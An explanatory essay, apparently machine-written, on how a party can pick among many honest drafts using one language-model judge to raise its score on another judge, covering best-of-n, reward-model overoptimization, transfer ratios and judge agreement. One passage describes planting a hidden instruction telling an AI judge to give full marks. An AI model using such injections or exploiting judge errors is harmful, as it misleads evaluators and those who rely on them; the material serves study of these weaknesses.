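# Transfer of Selected Drafts Between Language-Model Judges, and Ensemble Defenses

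## How a party can choose its submission with an AI judge

A language-model judge is a language model that scores texts or picks the better of two. AI developers use judges to grade chatbots and train new models, researchers have tried them as peer reviewers, and dispute-resolution bodies now use related systems on the documents that parties file. Anyone who expects their submission to be judged this way can have an AI write many versions, score them with a judge, and submit the highest-scoring one. That version may have scored highest because it is better, or only because the judge made a mistake in its favour. Whoever runs the judge has a few possible defenses, chiefly combining several judges into a panel, keeping the judge secret or drawing it at random, and rewriting submissions before scoring them.

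Suppose a contractor refits a shop and sends a final invoice for $40,000. The client refuses to pay because the work finished three weeks late and the floor is uneven. The contractor answers that the client changed the plans twice and that the floor is within tolerance. They agree to mediate in writing. Each side sends one statement of at most 800 words, the mediator's AI scores each statement from 0 to 10 for how well the documents support it, and the mediator relies on those scores when proposing a settlement amount.

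The client writes one statement and sends it. The contractor has a language model write 16 drafts. All 16 use the same emails, photographs and change orders, and none contains anything untrue. They differ in what comes first, tone, length and how much space they give the change orders. A second model, the party's judge, scores the drafts. Suppose the average score is 6.0 and the best is 7.5. The contractor sends the highest-scoring draft, and a different model, the mediator's judge, scores it in the dispute.

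The mediator wants to measure merit, which is distinct from any judge's score. The contractor's legal position is equally strong in all 16 drafts, so their merit can differ only in how fully or clearly they set out the evidence. The drafts probably do differ somewhat in this way, but it would be surprising if that accounted for the whole 1.5 points.

The dispute is invented, but similar services exist. In the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, both sides of a documents-only construction case file position statements and evidence. The AI analyses the key issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. In Canada, ADR Chambers (2026) launched an arbitration platform for small claims on which the AI reaches the decision and a human reviews it before release. Neither service says it gives statements a numerical score, so the 0-to-10 score is a simplification.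 Both services are arbitration, where somebody imposes an outcome, while a mediator only helps the parties agree on one.

### Judges and reward models

The simplest way to get a judge is to ask a general-purpose model for a verdict. *BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark for help with legal briefs, prompts a model to rate an argument from 1 (ineffective) to 5 (exemplary) and justify the rating. A judge can also compare two texts. *TrustJudge* (2025) prints a prompt for this that asks for a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or a tie. The prompt also instructs the model to ignore the answers' order and length, which suggests that both can sway such judges.

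If the contractor has 16 drafts, scoring each one takes 16 calls to the model, while comparing every pair takes 120. The two methods can also produce different errors. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a study of fast decision models as substitutes for ordinary judges, found that grading texts one at a time largely removed a length bias that appeared when the model chose between two.

A reward model is a judge that developers train for the job. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a human or an AI marking the better one, and fit a model that gives each answer a number *r*. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, set out the usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two numbers fixes the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

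P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If two drafts have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring draft's chance to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a given prompt does not change the training objective. A raw 7.5 in this dispute may therefore not mean the same as a 7.5 in another dispute or from another reward model. Developers can fix the constant by adding a term to the training objective, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, or avoid the problem by training on ratings of single texts. The constant does not affect the contractor's choice among the 16 drafts, because they all answer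 the same prompt.

### Best-of-n

The standard name for the contractor's procedure is best-of-n. The contractor draws n drafts independently from the same model, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest score. This requires no training and no access to either model's internals.

Its effect on the writing has a known limit. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the texts that come out after selection and averages the logarithm of how much likelier selection has made each of them. Rank all the drafts the writing model could produce by their percentile *u* on the party's judge. Without selection every percentile is equally likely. With best-of-n the winner lands at *u* with density n·*u*^(n−1), because the other n − 1 drafts must all fall below it. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

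log n − (n−1)/n

in natural-log units, or nats. Ties between drafts can only lower the figure, so it is an upper bound, and Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, states it as one, with credit to Beirami and colleagues.

| Drafts written | Bound on the distance | Average percentile of the winner | Chance that a 1-in-100 quirk turns up in some draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 80th | 4% |
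| 16 | 1.84 nats | 94th | 15% |
| 64 | 3.17 nats | 98th | 47% |

These distances are small. Selection makes no text more than n times as likely as it was before, and it cannot produce a draft that the writing model would never have written. Best-of-16 may still be unsafe for the mediator because, as Wahi argues, a small distance limits how far the output moves but doesn't show where it moves. Suppose one draft in a hundred cites a building standard by its number, and the party's judge overrates any text that does. The last column of the table gives the chance that the contractor's batch contains such a draft. If the overrating is large enough, the judge will pick that draft, even if nobody knows about the quirk.

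A judge that gives every draft two points too many is badly wrong, but it still ranks the drafts correctly, so the error doesn't change which one the party submits. Only errors that differ between drafts can change that choice.

### When a higher score stops meaning a better text

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic experiment on selecting too hard. Its models belong to the GPT-3 generation, but later work still starts from it. Human preference labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They used each small model as a proxy to pick the best of n answers, and checked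 the picks with the gold model.

As n grew, the proxy's score for the chosen answers kept rising. The gold score rose at first, flattened, and then fell. That pattern is overoptimization. With *d* for the square root of the KL distance, the gold score followed

R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

which peaks at *d* = α/2β. The researchers settled on this curve using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, where it still fitted. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so one could select harder against them before the gold score turned down.

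Two mechanisms are at work, and the first is noise. If a judge's score is merit plus an independent error, the highest-scoring draft is likely to have an error in its favor, much as the winner of an auction is likely to have overestimated the prize. When merit and error both follow bell curves, the share of the gain that is merit equals the variance of merit divided by the sum of the two variances. If the contractor's drafts vary as much in the judge's error as they do in merit, 0.75 of the 1.5 points is real improvement and the other 0.75 is overstatement, meaning the rise in score beyond the rise in merit. The selected draft is still better than average, and noise of this kind never makes harder selection harmful on its own.

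So the fall in the gold score needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to selection, which moves the texts outside the range of the proxy's training data. In their example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it well after extra length has stopped improving the answers.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the expected true score with best-of-n selection changes direction at most once as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or (less intuitively) fall and then rise. The pattern depends on how the judge's errors relate to its high scores, and the contractor cannot determine from the scores alone which one applies.

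With 16 drafts, *d* is at most about 1.4, compared with roughly 3.2 at the upper end of the 2022 experiment's range, so the contractor is applying only mild selection. I expect noise to be the bigger problem in that range, though a weak enough judge could change this. The experiment also has a limitation, which its authors acknowledge, because reward models correlate with one another. When the gold model makes the same mistake as the proxy, it counts the mistake as quality, and a mediator's judge could do the same.

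### What the party may know about the mediator's judge

So far the contractor has picked a judge without considering which one the mediator uses. How well that works depends on what the contractor can find out.

If the contractor knows nothing about the mediator's judge, it can only use any capable model and hope that good judges broadly agree. If the mediator has disclosed the supplier, the contractor can choose a judge from the same model family, meaning models from one developer that share training data, methods or a base model. If the contractor knows the exact model and it is publicly sold, the contractor can run it, but may not have the mediator's instructions and scoring guide, which can matter a good deal. If the contractor has those too, the two judges are the same, and the whole 1.5 points should reappear, apart from run-to-run variation.

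Scores on trial submissions are more useful to a party than the name of the judge's model. A contractor who can send drafts to the mediator's own system and see the results doesn't need to know which model it uses. A similar service already exists. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator that applies "the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator" and is meant for one party alone. According to the association's *Resolution Simulator* page, the party uploads the materials for both sides, corrects the AI's summaries, and gets an issue-by-issue analysis with a simulated decision. In a real case before the AI Arbitrator, the parties never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. The law firm Dechert already advises clients to organise submissions "with AI readability in mind" and to use the simulator for a trial run.

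Using the simulator is much like rehearsing a case before a colleague, and it has honest uses, such as finding out that a claim is weak before paying to bring it. It returns a reasoned decision rather than a score, and a human still decides the real case. But in principle, a party could hold the other side's papers fixed and try 16 versions of its own. The simulator is probably the best access an outsider can get, because the underlying system is specialised. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that the system's training drew on more than 1,500 past construction awards.

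Mediators can of course withhold all of this, and secrecy has costs and limits of its own.

### Honest drafts and planted instructions

Choosing among honest drafts is different from hiding a command in one. A contractor could slip a line into the statement, perhaps in white type, telling any AI reader to give full marks. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is an attack on the judge, so a mediator can ban it, and a search of the text can often find it. It may also backfire. *To Jev or Not to Jev* reports that planting notes to the evaluator in the texts of established benchmarks often raised the accuracy of ordinary language-model judges. For Anthropic's small model Haiku, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because the judge took the note as evidence against the text that carried it.

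The contractor's chosen draft contains no planted instructions, so a ban on them doesn't cover it. A careful lawyer could have written every sentence in a single attempt, and nothing in the text shows that the contractor rejected 15 other drafts. A ban on writing several drafts would therefore be unenforceable, and also rather odd.

### Where the evidence comes from

No experiment in mediation, arbitration or simulated courts appears to have tested the contractor's full procedure, in which one side selects its submission using one judge and a different judge scores it in the dispute. The much larger literature on negotiation may contain one.

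Research on AI mediators addresses other questions. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had people argue with an AI buyer over a basketball jersey and found that an AI mediator reduced negative emotion better than novice human mediators did. After each message, one model in the mediator rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10, but this score did not measure either party's merit. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), the disputants are also AI agents, and they follow set strategies for handling conflict. *ASP2LJ* (2025) is slightly more relevant because its AI lawyers improve through practice cases before an AI judge.

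The closest legal experiment is by Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*. They took 15 appeal cases that had divided the human judges, had four models write 1,200 arguments for the two sides, and put opposing arguments before 20 judge set-ups. Each writer was assigned to a side at random, so each would have won half the time before a judge that ignored the quality of advocacy. Depending on the judge, the stronger writers typically won 58% to 71% of the time, and the strongest writer beat the weakest 63% to over 90% of the time. Wording and argument can therefore sway these judges, and the same writers tended to do well before many of them. But nobody chose the arguments by score, and because the cases were hard and had no agreed answer, the results cannot separate deserved wins from judging errors.

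The nearest test of the selection step itself is an older study. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI debaters argue over comprehension questions about science-fiction stories, using a preference model to pick the most persuasive of up to 16 arguments. They then showed the debates to other judges as well. Judges found the right answer more often when both debaters selected their arguments this way, but more selection made judges less accurate when a single adviser argued alone. In the contractor's dispute both sides argue but only one selects, so it falls between these two cases.

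In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a related problem. They tuned the instructions for answering Swiss law-exam questions against one judge and scored the answers with another. Most of the remaining evidence comes from outside law, from reward models, chatbot benchmarks and automated peer review, where the texts are shorter or more technical and no opponent replies. Those experiments can measure the transfer ratio, which is the fraction of a gain like the contractor's 1.5 points that remains after a change of judge, but no one has yet checked whether their numbers apply to a mediation.

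## What it means for a draft's advantage to carry over

The party's judge scored the contractor's chosen draft 1.5 points above the average of the 16 drafts. If the mediator's judge also scores it above average, saying that the advantage has carried over could mean that the draft gets a higher score in the dispute, that it has more merit, or that the mediator's judge has repeated a mistake the party's judge made. The contractor only needs the higher score, while the mediator wants the better statement to score higher.

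Suppose the chosen draft puts each signed change order next to the delay it caused, while most of the others list the change orders at the end. This lets a reader check in a minute how much of the three weeks' delay came from the client's changes. Both judges are right to score the draft higher, because this makes it better.

Suppose instead the chosen draft is the one that cites a building standard by number. The contractor's file holds emails, photographs and change orders but no measurement of the floor, so the citation doesn't show whether the floor is within tolerance. If both judges reward the citation anyway, the draft gets a higher score even though it is no better.

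The mediator would see the same number in either case. The draft may also lose some of its advantage when the mediator's judge scores it. For example, if only the party's judge gives points for numbered headings, the draft will lose those points.

### The parts of a score

For any one draft, write the two judges' scores as sums:

party's judge: S₁ = a₁ + M + C + U₁

mediator's judge: S₂ = a₂ + M + C + U₂

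M is the draft's merit compared with the contractor's average draft. C is the shared error, which both judges make about this draft, and U₁ and U₂ are their private errors. All four average zero over the drafts the writing model could produce.

The offset *a* includes everything that is the same for all the contractor's drafts, such as the strength of the underlying claim and the judge's general leniency. It cannot affect which draft the contractor sends, but it can affect the settlement. If the mediator's judge favors contractors in general, this contractor benefits whichever draft it sends.

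Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split judges' scores in nearly the same way. They also prove that nobody can separate merit from shared error using the scores alone. If we count the effect of some feature of the drafts, such as citing a standard, as merit instead of shared error, every judge's score stays the same, so the scores can't show which description is right. Adding judges doesn't help if they make the same mistake. Separating the two requires outside evidence, such as a human mediator's own reading of the drafts, or assumptions about what the errors look like. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty in *CARE*. They treat true quality and the judges' common biases as hidden factors behind a table of scores, and then have to work out which factor is quality.

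Private error can arise even between two runs of the same model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports on two small OpenAI models that scored the same answers in 50 trials. Measurement error made up 23% of the variance in one model's scores and 42% in the other's. Those answers came from 29 questions, and drafts of a single statement probably differ less, so noise would make up a larger share of the variance. A contractor that runs the same judge as the mediator may therefore still lose a good part of the gain, though it can limit the loss by averaging several scores for each draft.

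### How much of the gain survives a change of judge

The contractor selects on S₁ alone. If the two judges' scores are jointly normal, a draft's expected score on the mediator's judge is a straight-line function of its score on the party's judge:

E[S₂ | S₁] − mean(S₂) = (Cov(S₁, S₂) / Var(S₁)) × (S₁ − mean(S₁))

The drafts are independent, so once the winner's own S₁ is known, the other 15 scores add no information about its S₂. The line therefore applies to the winner as it does to any other draft. Averaging over many possible batches gives

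expected gain on the mediator's judge = (Cov(S₁, S₂) / Var(S₁)) × expected gain on the party's judge

and the fraction in front is the transfer ratio. If merit, shared error and private error are unrelated to one another, the covariance is Var(M) + Var(C), because those are the only parts that the two scores have in common. The same argument gives the gain in merit, with Var(M) on top of the fraction.

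The breeder's equation describes the same effect in animal breeding. When a farmer breeds from the cows with the highest milk yields, the daughters have only part of their mothers' advantage, because some of it came from luck or good pasture. In the dispute, the part of a draft's advantage that comes from merit or from errors the two judges share carries over to the mediator's judge, but the part that comes from the private error of the party's judge does not.

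As an example, suppose scores are measured in units of the standard deviation of merit among the contractor's drafts, so merit has variance 1. Suppose also that shared error and each judge's private error each have variance 0.5. Each judge's scores then have variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. The best of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft's score from the party's judge is on average 2.50 above the mean. The two judges' scores have covariance 1.5, which makes the transfer ratio 1.5/2, or 0.75. The winning draft's score from the mediator's judge is therefore on average 1.87 above the mean, of which 1.25 is merit and 0.62 is shared error. The mediator's judge also makes private errors, but these average zero for the winning draft because the contractor didn't select on them.

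| Drafts written | Gain on the party's judge | Gain on the mediator's judge | of which merit | of which shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.09 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 1.25 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 2.49 | 1.66 | 0.83 |

If the 2.50 units correspond to the contractor's 1.5 points, the mediator's judge scores the chosen draft about 1.1 points above average, and 0.75 of a point is merit. The transfer ratio is the same in every row because, on these assumptions, writing more drafts increases the gain without changing the proportions of its parts.

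A transfer ratio of 0.75 is compatible with very different amounts of merit. If merit had variance 1.5 and the judges shared no error, the score from the mediator's judge would still rise by 1.87, and all of the rise would reflect merit. The score would rise by the same amount if the drafts didn't differ in merit and shared error had variance 1.5, but the mediator would then be rewarding only the judges' shared errors.

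The two gains also have to be on a common scale. If the mediator's judge spreads its scores twice as widely, the raw ratio doubles even though the judges agree no more than before. Dividing each judge's scores by their standard deviation across drafts of the same statement fixes this, and the transfer ratio then equals the correlation between the two judges' scores on those drafts.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested this kind of calculation on language models that rewrite their own instructions. The model wrote four new versions at a time, and they picked the one that scored best on a small set of questions, then checked it on many others. Across nine set-ups, the normal formula predicted the share of the winner's advantage that would hold up, with an average error of 0.064. With 16 questions in the small set, that share ranged from 1% to 51%.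 This is good evidence for the arithmetic of selection, though the scoring errors came from using few questions rather than from a language model's preferences in prose.

The round-number variances in the worked example may be too generous. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered each question in a chatbot benchmark ten times, and the same five models scored every answer from 1 to 10. Among one model's answers to the same question, the variance common to all the judges (merit plus shared error) was between 0 and 0.27, and the leftover variance was between 0.56 and 1.49. If the leftover were all private error, the transfer ratio would be below 0.2. The real ratio must be higher, because the leftover also includes judges being harsher or kinder on particular questions, which is an offset. Still, 16 drafts from one model on one prompt may give the contractor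 less to choose from than the example assumes. The contractor could increase the variety, and with it the gain, by asking for different structures or using several writing models.

### When one side writes 64 drafts and the other writes 4

Suppose the contractor selects from 64 drafts and the client from 4, with the same variances on both sides. The contractor gains 2.49 on the mediator's judge and the client gains 1.09. If the two sides' drafts would score the same on average without selection, the contractor leads by 1.4 units, or about 0.84 points on the 0-to-10 scale. About 0.93 units of the lead come from merit and 0.47 from shared error. The contractor has sixteen times as many drafts but gains only a little more than twice as much, because the expected maximum of a normal sample grows very slowly with its size.

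The mediator might tolerate the part of the advantage that comes from merit, much as mediators tolerate one side having a better lawyer. The part that comes from shared error is harder to defend because it can make the worse statement score higher. Suppose the client's average draft has 1.2 units more merit than the contractor's. After both sides have selected, the client's statement is still better by about 0.27 on average, but the mediator's judge scores the contractor's higher by about 0.2. With these variances, and a judge that has no general bias toward either side, the average ranking is reversed in this way whenever the client's initial lead is between 0.93 and 1.4.

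If both sides wrote 64 drafts, their gains would cancel on average, though each statement's score would still overstate its merit by 0.83. Sixty-four drafts of 800 words cost very little, so a gap like this would more likely arise because one side hadn't heard of the method than because it couldn't afford it.

### Why a judge's overall correlation with quality misleads

Developers often report how well a judge's scores correlate with quality across many prompts. A judge can do well on that measure by distinguishing strong cases from weak ones, but choosing among the contractor's drafts requires a different skill, distinguishing better from worse versions of the same case.

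In the worked example, suppose the strength of claims varies between disputes with a variance of 8, and the judge assesses it perfectly. The judge's scores then correlate with quality at 0.95 across all disputes, but still at only 0.71 across the contractor's 16 drafts.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt came with four answers from Llama models, and each answer had a reference score for quality. GPT-5 rated the answers from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer GPT-5 rated highest captured 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have delivered. GPT-5 found the best answer 31.6%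 of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick.

Most of the judge's overall agreement with the reference scores came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 81% of the variance in those scores. A judge could therefore agree fairly well with the reference scores just by recognizing which prompts tended to get poor answers. Adding a deliberately bad answer to each set raised the overall correlation to 0.82 but didn't change the judge's ability to rank the four serious answers.

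Coarse scoring was partly responsible for the low captured share. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and two-thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. When Landesberg had it compare the answers in 7,000 pairs directly, the captured share rose from 21% to 61%. But in smaller tests with four answers per prompt, comparing every pair did worse than rating each answer separately.

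Landesberg's figures also provide a test of the normal model, which implies that the captured share equals the within-prompt correlation. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, five judges had within-prompt correlations of 0.70, 0.47, 0.42, 0.27 and 0.23, and captured 69%, 44%, 48%, 24% and 19% of the possible gain, respectively. This is a close match for such a simple model. However, the reference scores are only a proxy for quality, so any error they share with a judge counts as success here.

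The results were worse in the test most like the contractor's situation, a pilot in which one model wrote all four answers. The within-prompt correlation was 0.29, but the judge captured only 2% of the possible gain. The pilot had 24 prompts, too few to tell whether drafts from a single writer are unusually hard to rank or the result was due to chance.

A mediator could easily be misled in the same way. Checking a language-model judge against the outcomes of a hundred past disputes shows whether it can recognize a strong claim. But the mediator would need people to rank several versions of the same statement to learn how the judge would handle 16 versions of one.

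### When the assumptions fail

The calculation above assumes normal distributions, a fixed pool of drafts, and errors unrelated to merit. Real drafts and judges will violate all of these assumptions to some extent.

Very large errors are rare under a normal distribution. With heavier tails they are more common, and a search for the highest score will find them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error determines whether pushing a measure too far is useless for the real goal or harmful to it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that heavy-tailed errors can eliminate the entire gain in true value in the limit of extreme optimization. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyze best-of-n when merit has an upper limit and errors are independent of it. If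 the errors are normal, merit keeps improving as n grows. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails, merit levels off. If the tails are heavier still, merit eventually falls back to the average for a draft picked at random.

The transfer ratio depends on which part of the score has the heavy tail. If it is the private error of the party's judge, the winner will increasingly be a draft about which that judge made a huge mistake. The mediator's judge won't repeat the mistake, so the ratio will fall below 0.75. If the heavy tail is in the shared error, the mediator's judge will repeat the mistake. The ratio then climbs toward 1 while merit makes up less and less of the gain, so a high transfer ratio is not a reason for a mediator to be reassured. If the heavy tail is in merit, the real improvement will be larger than the normal formula gives. For example, if one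 draft in 50 cites an email that settles the argument about the delay, a decent judge will pick it out.

Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers to each prompt. In only six combinations were the answers in the top eighth of scores worse than the average answer, and all six involved writing code. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, sampled 8,192 answers per prompt and plotted a large reward model's scores for four of the prompts. The four distributions were not quite normal. Each had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones, which would make the gain from selection somewhat smaller than the formula predicts. Even so, their rule, derived from normal scores, closely fitted how the best achievable gain grew with the judge's training data. So the normal model is probably a fair approximation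 for a contractor with 16 drafts, at least outside code.

The assumption of a fixed pool is easier to violate. A contractor does so by revising the best draft and scoring the revisions, or by adjusting the writing model's instructions until the scores go up. Over repeated rounds with one judge, score gains from its private errors can build up. After many rounds with the same 16 test questions, Hu and Tang's models scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on fresh ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. A similar buildup in the dispute would lower the transfer ratio, although revision may also produce drafts with more merit than any in the original pool.

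Wahi uses a toy example with five possible outputs, whose true rewards are known exactly, to show that changing the instructions can work better or worse than selecting drafts. With one faulty judge, selection first raised the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowered it toward 0.10 as n grew. Changing the instructions within a limited range ended with a true reward of 0.60. With another faulty judge, a modest change to the instructions cut the true reward to 0.04, while the judge's score reached 0.87.

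Errors may also depend on merit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the gain in merit per point of score for normal variables that are related:

(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

where *a* is the variance of merit, *b* the variance of the error, and *c* their covariance. In the worked example *a* and *b* are both 1, so merit remains half of the gain on the party's judge, but the size of the gain changes. Suppose both judges tend to overrate the weaker drafts, perhaps because those are wordier, and the covariance between merit and shared error is −0.5. With 16 drafts, the gain in merit drops from 1.25 to 0.88 and the transfer ratio drops from 0.75 to 0.5. If the covariance is +0.5, the judges exaggerate real differences, merit rises by 1.53, and the ratio is 0.83.

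A judge may also be less consistent on poor drafts than on good ones. Its score for a muddled chronology, for instance, may be close to a guess. Gui and colleagues prove that this can be enough to make selection harmful even when the errors are normally distributed. As n grows, the top-scoring draft is more and more often a poor one with a large error in its favor, until the chosen draft is worse than a random one. If those errors are private to the contractor's judge, the mediator's judge won't repeat them, and the contractor hurts its own case by searching harder. If the two judges share the errors, the contractor's score goes up but the mediator receives a worse statement.

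## How far different judges agree about the same drafts

The worked example assumed a transfer ratio of 0.75. Eisenstein and colleagues measured this ratio most directly. They made 25 near-copies of one reward model, selected texts with one copy, and scored them with the others.

### An experiment with 25 near-identical judges

They first trained five language models from scratch on one large collection of web pages, using T5, an older Google design. The models differed only in their random seed, which set each model's starting values and determined which of the pages it read. They then made five reward models from each language model, using the same preference data but a new seed each time. That gave 25 reward models for each task, and they repeated the procedure at three sizes, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters.

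In the two relevant tasks, a writing model either summarized Reddit posts or replied to a user as a helpful assistant. The 25 reward models performed almost equally well on ordinary test pairs. The largest ones picked the summary that people preferred 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation across the 25 of only 0.8 percentage points.

The researchers then ran best-of-n, with up to 64 summaries per post and up to 32 replies per conversation. One reward model picked the winner, and others scored it. Some of these other judges had grown out of the same pretrained model as the selecting judge, and some out of a different one. These are the results for the largest models:

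| Texts | No selection | Selecting judge | Same pretraining | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 0.673 | 2.881 | 2.631 | 2.349 |
| Replies, best of 32 | 0.588 | 2.293 | 2.097 | 1.963 |

Each reward model was used in turn to select and to score, so differences of scale should largely average out and the gains can be divided directly. For summaries, the gain was 2.208 on the selecting judge, 1.958 on judges with the same pretraining and 1.676 on judges with different pretraining, which gives transfer ratios of about 89% and 76%. For replies, the ratios are 89% and 81%.

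Larger models lost about as much as smaller ones in the move to a judge with different pretraining. For summaries, the ratio was 80% at the smallest size, 74% at the middle size and 76% at the largest.

The number of drafts made even less difference. With the largest models and different pretraining, the ratio for summaries was 76% at every step from 2 to 64 drafts. This matches the normal model's prediction and suggests that a few huge private errors didn't determine which drafts won.

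At 76%, the contractor would keep about 1.1 of the 1.5 points. The figure in the dispute could be lower, because these judges had the same design, source of web pages and preference data, and a mediator's judge from another developer might share none of these. It could also be higher, because these judges were weak by current standards, and two stronger judges could agree more closely simply because both are better at recognizing a good draft.

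### Different winners, similar gains

The same reward models often disagreed about which draft was best. When choosing among 64 summaries, two of the largest models picked the same one 43% of the time if they had the same pretraining and 26% of the time if they did not. Random picks would match 1.6% of the time. With 16 summaries, the contractor's number, the rates were 57% and 40%.

Three-quarters of the gain from one judge's selection carries over to a second judge, even though the two usually pick different winners. This is possible because the second judge can score the chosen draft well above average without ranking it first.

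Suppose two judges' scores correlate at 0.76 and both follow a bell curve. The draft that the first judge scores highest out of 64 is on average 2.34 standard deviations above that judge's mean, and 0.76 × 2.34, or 1.78, above the second judge's mean. That puts it at about the 96th percentile of the second judge's scores, or roughly third out of 64, so the second judge would have picked a different draft but still rates this one far above a typical one.

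The normal model also predicts how often the judges should agree on a winner. With only two drafts and a correlation of ρ, the probability is

P(same winner) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

For ρ = 0.76 this gives 77.5% agreement on pairs, compared with the 78.1% observed between reward models with different pretraining. With 64 drafts, the same correlation gives a little under 30%, compared with the 26% observed. A single correlation therefore accounts for both results fairly well.

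If a mediator ran the contractor's 16 drafts through two judges with a correlation of 0.76, the judges would choose different winners more often than not, but most of the gain from selecting on one judge would still carry over to the other. A mediator who saw only the different winners could easily conclude, wrongly, that selecting on one judge does little on the other.

### Current judges from different developers

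Nobody appears to have repeated the 25-judge experiment with current models from competing developers. The largest recent comparison, *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gave 21 judges 50,013 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same request. On average, two judges agreed on the better answer 74% of the time. Under the normal model, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68, not far below the figure for the near-identical T5 models.

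Agreement was below average on a difficult 23% of the pairs, where at least a third of the judges that gave a clear verdict sided with the minority. Two judges agreed on these pairs only 49.8% of the time, no better than chance. Cao and colleagues selected these pairs for disagreement, so the figure was bound to be low. The group matters to the dispute because the contractor's drafts may well resemble it. All 16 drafts present the same evidence and none contains a falsehood, so the judges are left to choose between styles and emphases.

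*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how alike language models' answers are, similarly found that scores from reward models and prompted judges followed human ratings less closely when people had rated the competing answers about equally good.

Cao and colleagues also investigated why the judges disagreed by having each one compare the two answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness. After the researchers dropped two judges that were badly swayed by the order of the answers, they found that even judges who chose different winners agreed about which answer had more of a given attribute 85.9% of the time. In one case, the remaining 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two home-workout plans, but all 19 found one plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found the other more insightful.

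Much of the disagreement therefore came from how much weight each judge gave to different attributes. The researchers estimated those weights from each judge's choices, and the average correlation between two judges' weights was 0.61. Differences in weighting don't explain all the disagreement, because judges that chose different winners agreed only 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy, one of the attributes that mattered most to the verdict.

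In the dispute, both judges would probably notice that a draft sets each change order beside the delay it caused. The gain will transfer if both also consider that important. A detailed scoring guide could help with this, provided the contractor has a copy. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) includes a small comparison consistent with this. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model ranked answers with a Kendall correlation of 0.44 when the criterion was a single sentence about what the user wanted to hear. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.75 with a concrete criterion. Ignoring ties, those correlations mean agreement on 72% and 87% of pairs. The change of model may explain part of the difference.

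Judges can also fail to agree at all. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, built on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on sets of eight answers from a small Qwen model. The reward models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems, but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If the latter figure applied to the contractor's drafts, choosing the draft that the party's judge scored highest would slightly lower the expected score from the mediator's judge.

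Results from one pair of modest reward models are weak evidence that the transfer ratio is negative in general. The contrast between the two tasks is more informative. A mathematical answer is either right or wrong, and a competent judge can detect which. On problems for which the Qwen model had produced at least one correct answer, the two reward models ranked a correct one first 73% and 66% of the time. Responses to open-ended prompts aren't right or wrong in this way, so their rankings depend much more on each judge's preferences.

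### Legal and argumentative text

A mediation statement falls somewhere between a mathematics problem and an open-ended prompt, because it involves both matters of fact, such as whether the client signed a change order, and matters of taste, such as how forcefully to say so. There is little direct evidence on how far judges agree about writing of this kind.

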